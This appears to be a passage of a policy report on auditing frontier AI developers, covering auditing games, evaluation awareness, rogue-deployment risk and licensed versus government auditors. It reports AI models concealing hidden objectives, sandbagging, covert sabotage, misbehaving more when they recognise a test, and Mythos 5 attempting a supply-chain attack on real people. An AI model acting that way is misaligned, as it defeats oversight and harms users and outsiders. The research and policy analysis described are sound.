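In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed such games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) to check whether audits work. They trained a language model to pursue an objective that was a form of reward hacking (seeking a high score in training by unintended means), and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four human teams investigated the model and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

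Four teams and one model are too few to establish a success rate, and people cannot replay the game once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents attempted the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%. The most useful aids were a search tool for the model's training data and interpretability tools, which help an investigator see what is happening inside a model. An outside auditor with only black-box access would have neither. Anthropic used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

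Taylor and colleagues ran a game that was harder because it included innocent models. The red team supplied five models, two of which were sandbagging, and gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. They then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so they still classified only two of the five correctly. This ambiguity is a much bigger problem for an auditor who has to say whether a model was hiding something than for one who only wants to know how dangerous it could be.

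Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to evade audits. Using transcripts produced by an automated agent, a researcher from the company correctly told the three from two harmless models within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs. The researcher found clear evidence against the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. That evidence was lost when the agent averaged over about 2,100 transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehaviour.

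Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing methods more systematically on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and was allowed ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could use only ordinary chat. Adding the best tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped with some models but never matched the best black-box tools.

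How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who tried a tool only on the easy models would trust it far too much.

These games also don't show how well auditors would find faults that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually implant the behaviours through narrow extra training, and that a tool that works on these may not work on behaviours that arise naturally. Narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to find, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, but a red team that sets out to deceive auditors may also produce models that are harder to catch than any that arise by accident.

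### Models that respond to who is asking

One of the 14 hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then investigated how the model treated those users.

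In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, reported in *User awareness in frontier models* that models on the market also behave differently depending on who is asking, although apparently nobody had trained them to. They gave Claude models the name, email address and occupation of a supposed user, drawn from 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented employees of the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models had to predict their own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate their chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests. None of these tasks had a direct connection with the user.

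When the user was a well-known AI figure, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and they graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points and the likelihood of treating a borderline request as suspicious fell by 7.3 points. With the linguist Emily Bender, that likelihood rose by 14 points. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these shifts, but they worry that a model that can adjust to its user in this way could later hide its skills from particular people or manipulate them.

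Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and act differently because of it. *The Evaluation Differential* cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models covertly misbehaved more often when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation.

Both effects undermine the assumption that tests resemble real use. If Velmar's model behaves unusually well when it recognises a test or a tester, 1,000 clean results show how it treats auditors, not ordinary users, and running more tests would not fix this. The auditor cannot correct for it by assuming that the model is worse than it looks, because an audit could also make the model look more dangerous than it is. In Transluce's study, some researchers met more suspicion than an ordinary user would, and others met less.

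One response is to look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning and compare their frequency in tests and in ordinary use. The developer of a model called Beam did this, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Transluce's results support that caution. An older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces, while the newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. (Gemini 3.5 Flash, also recent, still did so in 63%.)

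Another response is to build tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The model showed about as much awareness of being tested as it did in real use. The researchers also used the replies to forecast how often various kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, then checked these forecasts and compared them with results from tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Where both methods applied and the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the other tests.

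The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. In the worst forecast, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies of a behaviour they call "calculator hacking", and the real figure was 35.2. They blame this mainly on differences between the simulated and the real environment, which engineers may be able to fix. Outside auditors do not normally have access to a company's conversations, but the method still gave useful, though weaker, predictions with a public collection of chats. Replaying conversations is less useful for studying the effect Transluce found, because removing users' names also removes the cue that changed the models' behaviour. An auditor could instead copy the design of Transluce's study and run each important test under several identities, including some that the model is likely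 to recognise.

Auditors could also observe models in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, favours sampling a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects in the same article that this cannot reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is sound for release decisions, but sampling can still show whether an earlier audit's conclusions still hold.

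### The company as a whole

Better tests would not be enough, because an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and treats the result as describing the whole. They identify four kinds, and Velmar could cause its auditor to make any of them.

The first is portfolio blindness, the mistake of examining only the best-behaved version of a model. Velmar's public chatbot passes every test, but the company's engineers use an unreleased version that has fewer restrictions and can change the company's code.

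Configuration drift occurs when a developer changes the setup around a model after an audit, so the auditor's findings no longer match the system in use. A month after the audit, Velmar lets the model browse the web and loosens a filter that had annoyed customers. The weights are identical, but the auditor never tested the model with web browsing and the looser filter.

Brundage and colleagues call the third error non-compositional safety. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, Velmar's model refuses to plan a break-in, but when a customer's software divides the job into small tasks and sends each one in a separate conversation, the model completes them all. The error can also make a company look worse than it is, since strong controls may keep a model with worrying tendencies from doing much harm.

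The last is boundary mismatch, where a company protects its product better than its secrets. Velmar checks its customers' identities and limits their use of the model, but keeps the weights on a poorly protected server. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the red-teamers tested. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

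To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. For the models and systems, the auditor lists every important version, including internal ones, and repeats some of the company's evaluations to confirm that staff ran them as described. The auditor can also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and deployed models to check that the models are the same.

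Records of computing hardware help the auditor find models that nobody mentioned. If Velmar's chips did far more work last quarter than its declared training runs and products required, the company may have an undisclosed project, or may not know what its staff are doing. The hardware also needs protection, since someone with access to it might be able to copy or alter a model.

To examine governance, the auditor finds out who can delay a release, how staff report problems and what happens to their reports. Documents such as release checklists and records of decisions show what is supposed to happen, and interviews show how far practice differs. Velmar's policy requires the safety team to approve every release, but three engineers separately tell the auditor that the last approval came two days after the launch. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily," because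 an auditor who receives a million files can get no more done than one who receives none.

The evaluation organisation METR carried out an assessment of this broader kind between February and March 2026, when it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Tests of a model can help assess means and motive, but opportunity depends on the company's security and monitoring.

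METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months, so these limits may no longer hold. The assessment also depended on the companies' goodwill, since any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its confidential information. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central to its conclusions.

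## The case for licensed private auditors

METR could study the agents inside four AI companies only because all four agreed to it. Some people want such examinations to be compulsory and carried out by private organisations under rules that a government sets and enforces. The best-known advocates are AVERI, a nonprofit research institute led by Miles Brundage, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs). IVOs are private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI developers. Lawmakers in several US states and in Congress have taken up versions of the idea.

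### Expertise, speed, confidentiality and divided power

Brundage and colleagues reject two simpler arrangements, self-assessment by companies and assessment by governments alone. Companies that assess themselves are "grading their own homework", which has a patchy record in other industries. If governments do all the assessing, the public depends on their having "the technical expertise, capacity, and agility" to do it well. With an industry of private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on either companies or governments.

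One argument for private auditors is expertise. A full audit of a frontier developer needs specialists in model testing, security and governance. Few organisations employ them all, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. Private firms can make these arrangements one contract at a time, and can pay salaries closer to those at AI companies than most civil services can. METR's study shows that a private body can do some of this work, but there are still too few capable organisations to make up an industry.

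Private auditors may also adapt faster. Tests specified in law could be out of date before the first audit. Under a licensing system, the government can specify the result it wants and let auditors choose the methods and revise them as models change.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their networks. AI developers could use similar arrangements, such as letting only part of the audit team read a sensitive document, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive for any auditor to see directly. Staff may speak more freely to a private auditor than to an agency that can fine their employer, although this advantage shrinks if the auditor must report to that agency.

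The last argument for licensed private auditors is that they keep one agency from holding too much power. An agency that tested every model, judged the results and decided which companies could continue could favour its friends and punish its critics, and nobody else would be in a position to notice its mistakes. With several licensed auditors, one can catch what another missed, while the government keeps the power to enforce the law. The drawback is that responsibility is also divided, so after a disaster the developer could say that the auditor approved the model, the auditor could say that it was licensed, and the government could say that it relied on the auditor's report.

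Brundage and colleagues do not expect a market to produce good auditors on its own. They want accreditation, disclosure of financial ties and a body that audits the auditors, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has an obvious way to influence it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

With the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose, readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies.

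| Level | Duration | Access and methods | What the auditor can rule out | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system | Faults in that system that the tests would reveal, if the company's information is accurate | The best existing practice, proposed as a starting point for all frontier AI |
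| AAL-2 | Months | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Some problems that an examination of one system would miss, but not careful deception | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Untried | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and covers all relevant systems and processes | More kinds of error and concealment, but not all significant deception | Not yet feasible |
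| AAL-4 | Untried | Verifies enough independently that the conclusion does not depend on the company's honesty | Any deception large enough to change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

In an AAL-1 audit of Velmar, the fictional developer from the previous section, the auditor might test the model that Velmar supplies and trust that it is the one on sale. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor might also learn that the safety approval came late. Neither audit could rule out a secret model, because Velmar's own hardware records might be incomplete.

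METR's study resembled AAL-2 in some respects. But a rival or foreign government that suspected a company of lying would have little reason to accept an AAL-2 audit as sufficient. Brundage and colleagues want developers, governments and philanthropists to fund research and trials that would make the upper two levels possible. Until then, a determined company could still deceive its auditors, even in a well-run audit.

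### Regulatory markets and the dispute over liability

The idea of licensing private overseers for AI predates these proposals. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments require each AI company to choose a private regulator, pay for its services and follow its rules. The government would license the regulators and set the outcome they had to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The regulators would devise their own ways to achieve it and compete for customers. The government could withdraw a regulator's licence if its customers did badly.

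Such competition could reward better and cheaper methods, but it could also reward leniency. Licensing prevents this only if the government can tell strict regulators from lax ones. That is feasible for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose the customers of a lax regulator cause a catastrophe every 50 years on average, and those of a strict regulator cause one every 500 years. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in five years is about 90% for the lax regulator (0.98^5) and 99% for the strict one (0.998^5). The government would probably see two clean records, so it would have to judge the regulators' work directly, which requires some of the expertise it had hoped to find in the market.

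California's SB 813 began as a voluntary version of this market, but the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it changed considerably. In an early draft, the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organisations would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from any that stopped meeting their requirements. Their plans would have had to cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and models that act autonomously or escape.

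A certificate would have helped developers in court. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage, and the model had a certificate at the time, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care. The person suing could still have won by producing enough evidence to rebut that presumption.

Supporters could argue that a voluntary scheme needs a reward, and that developers should know in advance what counts as reasonable care instead of learning it from a jury years later. Opponents could reply that injured people would have to overcome the presumption with evidence mostly held by the developer. A developer could also look for the most lenient certifier and, once certified, would have less reason to do more than the certificate required. The opponents have the better case as long as certifiers lack proven methods, because courts would be giving legal weight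 to judgements of unknown reliability. Later amendments removed the presumption.

### What the states require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, in early September 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. SB 813 now gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps to select and regulate IVOs with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups on standards and procedures, and each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature. The law's duties fall on the agency and the IVOs, and developers do not have to hire an IVO.

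AB 1405 covers auditors more generally and, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Registered auditors must sign a statement that they followed the law's requirements, and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have started two years sooner and barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The summary mentions no test of an auditor's skill, so buyers can't assume that a registered auditor is competent.

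The main state laws differ in whether they require frontier developers to have an outside audit:

| Law | What it requires | Outside audit of frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework and incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports, from January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Yes, from 2028 |
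| California SB 813 | Steps to select and regulate IVOs by January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | A register of AI auditors by January 2029 | No, but sets rules for those who conduct covered audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study | No |

SB 53 comes closest to requiring an audit by making developers disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but developers still decide what those third parties do. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Auditors could check developers against the frameworks that both laws require, but neither law requires an audit.

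The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The first audits could take place before California's register opens. Lau and colleagues report that Newsom also signed California's SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots (those designed to act as a friend or partner) to undergo outside child safety audits.

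### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal goes further than any of these laws. Three House Republicans and three House Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, says it would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another sponsor, Scott Franklin, stresses that it focuses on a handful of companies.

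The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of these developers would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Audits would apply only to developers in the two upper tiers, which the bill defines by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

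| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who examines it | A competent third party, which needs no licence | The same, plus a licensed IVO |
| What they examine | Whether the developer followed its own published safety framework | Also whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
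| How often | Every year | The IVO works continuously and reports at least every six months |

#### Compliance and acceptable risk

Suppose Velmar promises in its framework to test every model's hacking ability and to hold back any that can break into more than 45 of the 50 practice networks. A new model breaks into 44 and Velmar releases it. A compliance auditor would confirm that Velmar ran the test and kept to its limit, while an IVO would ask whether a limit of 45 makes sense.

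A rigorous compliance audit can still reveal little about safety if the framework is weak. The bill reduces this problem by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks. Compliance is still easier to judge than safety, because the auditor can compare the evidence with a written promise.

The IVO has to decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, a model meets this standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This scope is much narrower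 than that of the audits Brundage and colleagues propose, which would also consider harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

Comparing benefits with risks may permit more danger than the word "acceptable" suggests. If a model were likely to bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $500 billion disaster, an IVO that simply compared expected values would accept any chance of disaster below 4%, since 4% of $500 billion is $20 billion. The bill does not require this calculation, and an IVO could give more weight to the worst outcomes or to people who bear the risk without sharing in the benefits. But two competent IVOs could then reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, especially as they have no agreed criteria.

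How much risk the public should bear is a political choice, and the bill gives much of that choice to private organisations. The government keeps some control through the licence. An applicant must submit its proposed methods, and the Under Secretary may license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO's methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models the IVO has verified are found not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The government could therefore act against a poor IVO before a catastrophe, if it could recognise poor work.

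#### Reports and the 72-hour referral

The IVO would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad result or ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The IVO would also examine models that the developer uses only internally.

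If an IVO determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to restrict or suspend the model, which the IVO cannot do itself. The 72 hours start only when the IVO reaches its determination, so an IVO that spent two weeks deciding whether a risk was imminent would still meet the deadline.

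#### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

A developer that breaks the bill's audit rules, for example by denying an IVO the access it needs, would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A developer with the minimum revenue for the top tier, $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a single violation would cost it about 22% of its revenue for as long as the violation continued. A company with ten times the revenue would lose about 2%. Courts could also order developers to comply.

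A failed compliance audit could expose a developer to these penalties, because the bill requires large developers to follow their frameworks. An unfavorable opinion from an IVO would not by itself be a violation. The developer has to respond to the IVO's recommendations but has no general duty under the bill to carry them out, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. The IVO's opinion therefore has less direct legal force than a compliance audit unless the danger is imminent, even though it addresses the more important question.

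The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits if a catastrophic risk materialises in a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Victims could not sue over carelessness, however serious, or over property damage alone. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor. But this immunity removes most of the fear of lawsuits that keeps other professionals careful, so the threat of losing their licence would be almost all that keeps IVOs careful. Brundage and colleagues favour more limited protection, and only for auditors who follow established best practice.

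Unlike the early draft of SB 813, the FRONTIER Act does not give developers a presumption of reasonable care. An injured person could still sue a developer under ordinary state law.

#### Pre-emption of state laws

The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill is aimed at. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI. So California could probably keep its child safety audits for companion chatbots, but Illinois would probably lose its audits of frontier developers.

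The sponsors want to spare companies from having to follow differing state rules. A single national audit would also use scarce auditors more efficiently than several overlapping ones. But states could no longer try different approaches and learn which works best, even though the bill relies on competition among auditors to improve methods. The bill also sets no delay for pre-emption, but gives developers at least a year before their first federal compliance audit. Unless Congress changed this, state requirements could disappear before federal ones replaced them.

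#### Support and current status

At a meeting with lawmakers in September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. CBS News describes OpenAI as supporting "parts of" the bill, so Lehane's statement should not count as an endorsement of its penalties, its definition of acceptable risk or its pre-emption of state law.

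Two weeks later, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that commits their companies to use independent external auditors and to have an independent committee review the findings. Lau and colleagues count this among the voluntary measures that companies and the White House adopted while binding safeguards stalled in Congress. The accord may give auditors useful experience, but it does not create the licensed oversight that the bill's sponsors want.

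The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only its introduction and its referral to two House committees on the same day. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to consider it in September and to add language on containing AI systems. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

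If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Audits would take time to begin even if the bill passed quickly. If the new Congress enacted the same text in July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable IVO was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one, and that deadline could easily fall in early 2029.

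## The case for government examiners

Under the FRONTIER Act, private IVOs would examine the largest developers, but only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model. Supporters of government examiners want public officials to do more of the examining, at least where a mistake could kill many people. They argue that a public body can combine security clearance, independence from clients, and the legal power to demand access and stop a release.

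Suppose Velmar refuses to let an auditor test the unreleased model that its engineers use. A private auditor with an ordinary contract can record the refusal or resign, whereas a public examiner with statutory powers can order Velmar to provide the model and fine it if it doesn't. Legislators can give private auditors similar backing. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would penalise developers that deny an IVO access.

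Government examiners' security clearances are harder to replace. To test whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, an examiner has to know which answers are correct, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The results are sensitive too, because attackers could use a list of the prompts that worked. Private auditors can apply for clearances, but the government decides who gets one and what each holder may see.

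A public examiner also loses no income by giving a company bad news. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the developer to be lenient because they hope to be chosen again. A public examiner may still have political superiors who don't want to hear bad news.

### When a public body should run an audit

Stein and colleagues compared nine US auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, radio devices and company accounts, to work out which audits government should carry out. Officials were most involved in regimes with high "criticality", which depends on the four factors below.

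| Factor | How Stein and colleagues apply it to advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | High, because the technology is changing and its effects are hard to estimate |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Disputed, with scenarios from fairly minor to catastrophic |
| Cost of checking the developer's claims | High for adversarial tests, lower for standard benchmarks |
| Sensitivity of the information | High for tests that reveal routes to misuse, lower for black-box tests |

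In aviation, where criticality is high, public bodies help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors. When criticality is low, efficiency matters more, and private auditors have the advantage if there are many audits to do. By this reasoning, Norvale's hiring tool would normally go to a private auditor, since the tests are fairly standard and a government could not examine every such product.

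For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. They would leave governance audits, security audits and some black-box tests to private auditors under public oversight. Assigning security audits to private auditors is the weakest part of this division. Private firms have long experience with them, but a report on how to steal a developer's weights is extremely sensitive, which by Stein and colleagues' own criteria favours a public examiner.

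The nine cases show what governments do, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the audits made anyone safer. They assume that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the risk. Their comparison with aviation therefore makes government examination of AI look reasonable but does not prove that it would succeed.

### What the British and American institutes do

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models, often before release, and publishes research on them. It can examine open-weight models without asking the developer, because anyone can download the weights. In one such study, it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

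The institute cannot compel developers to let it test unreleased or closed models, so it depends on voluntary agreements, such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the first time that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the two companies would not give the institute access to their new models. The institute did later test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But an examiner who can lose access at any time has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, as a private auditor does.

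An investigation published in October 2026 shows what such an institute can contribute. During a test of hacking ability that July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the test. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. The institute had switched on internet access and was testing the model with its cyber safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not do. The institute says no harm resulted.

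To find out why this happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test as a simulation. They read the model's reasoning and separately asked it what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

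This is good evidence that a public body can do technically demanding work and publish results that embarrass both a developer and itself. It also shows the risk of such work, because the examiner's own test exposed outsiders to an attack. The institute could not have ordered Anthropic to change or withdraw the model, whatever it found.

The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a worse position. It is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic giving it access to major new models before and after release. A more recent order asks AI companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*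 (2026). The testing framework under that order is also voluntary. The administration finalised it in August 2026 but still had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check what companies had to provide, or when.

CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the centre hired and fired a director within days in April, lost the next one a few months later and has had no permanent leader since. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to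 the White House.

Some people think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry. Since CAISI no longer publishes its findings, outsiders would have little chance of noticing this. A government examiner with no clients may still lack independence. Supporters of public examination therefore need to protect the examiner from politicians as well as companies, for instance with fixed terms for directors and a legal duty to publish.

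### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the legal powers that both institutes lack. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying with the law. It may also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code.

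The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, provided that they are independent of AI developers. The government still controls who examines the model, but doesn't need to employ every specialist itself.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Velmar had a turnover of €4 billion, it would risk a fine of up to €120 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers do not need the AI Office's approval before a release, so an evaluation might not begin until the model is in use.

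The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the Act, fills part of this gap. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter promise to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and adequate information security, and the developer must give them enough access, information, time and resources.

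The Code lets a developer do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the Code's conditions for a safe reference model. This saves scarce experts from repeating work, but the developer makes the comparison, at least at first. The second is when the developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few qualified evaluators, developers could rely on this second exception for the newest and least understood risks.

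### The power to stop a model

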